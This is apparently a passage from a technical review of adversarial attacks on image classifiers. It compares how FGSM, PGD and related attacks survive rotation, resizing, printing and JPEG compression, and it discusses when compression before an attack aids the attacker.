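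The table gives success rates on Inception v3 with a budget of 16, before and after adding this method. "Combined change" means shrinking the image to half size, rotating it by 30 degrees and shifting it by 20 pixels in each direction.

| Attack | No change | Rotation by −30° | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.9% → 63.2% | 72.6% → 83.0% | 72.0% → 87.3% |
| PGD | 100% → 100% | 60.0% → 85.2% | 38.7% → 82.0% |
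| Momentum | 100% → 100% | 84.2% → 92.4% | 66.0% → 86.7% |
| Random resizing | 100% → 99.9% | 94.9% → 94.9% | 70.7% → 90.0% |

PGD gained most from including transformations in the objective, and its success rate after the combined change more than doubled. Repeated steps therefore don't cause fragility by themselves. An ordinary iterative attack can rely on fragile details because its objective doesn't penalize them. Once the objective includes transformations, repeated steps can even help. Making the perturbations more durable lowered FGSM's success rate on unchanged images by 17 percentage points but didn't lower PGD's.

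The attack with random resizing supports the same conclusion, although it doesn't use the new gradient. It was designed to transfer better, but it also survived rotation far better than FGSM. Xiang's group also ran EOT as a baseline, with 50 samples and 50 steps. EOT succeeded on 82.1% of images after the rotation and 52.6% after the combined change, and took about 100 times as long as their best attack.

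They also printed attacked images and photographed them in three settings. Inception v3 labelled 11.8% to 15.3% of the photos correctly under random resizing alone, but 5.5% to 10.5% with the new method added.

These results do not show whether overfitting or spatial frequency explains why some perturbations survive better. Blurring the gradient makes the attack less dependent on exact positions, but it also makes the perturbation smoother, as Xiang's group observed. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to compare perturbations computed with and without transformations in the objective, all with equal ℓ2 norms and equal shares of each frequency.

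### When compression helps the attacker

Compression can also strengthen an attack if it happens before the attack. Evans and colleagues studied attacks on images that were already compressed. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 labelled 79.26% of clean images correctly, and FGSM alone reduced this to 23.38%. Accuracy was 8.46% when JPEG compression came before FGSM and 45.86% when it came after.

Evans's group attributes the difference to a smaller lead for the true class. They examined the surroundings of 100 correctly labelled images by moving each image along its gradient and along a random direction. With stronger compression, the network gave the true label to a smaller part of these surroundings, and the true class's average lead shrank. In the first-order model, compression before the attack lowers m, so a smaller G is enough. Compression after the attack also lowers m, but it removes part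 of the perturbation, which lowers r.

Compression may strengthen the attack less than those figures indicate. The paper gives accuracy under FGSM without compression, at a stated budget of about 8, as 23.4% in the text but 10.03% in a table. In a separate comparison at equal budgets, from about 5 to 20, compressing first lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. On six networks trained to resist attacks, the drop was 7 to 9 points at a budget of 8. Some of the lost accuracy must come from compression itself, which causes errors even without an attack.

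The same trade-off can explain why stronger JPEG compression eventually stopped helping the defender in the tests by Das's and Aydemir's groups. Up to a point, compression removes more of the perturbation's effect than of the true class's lead. Beyond that point, the lead is so small that even a weakened perturbation can change the label.
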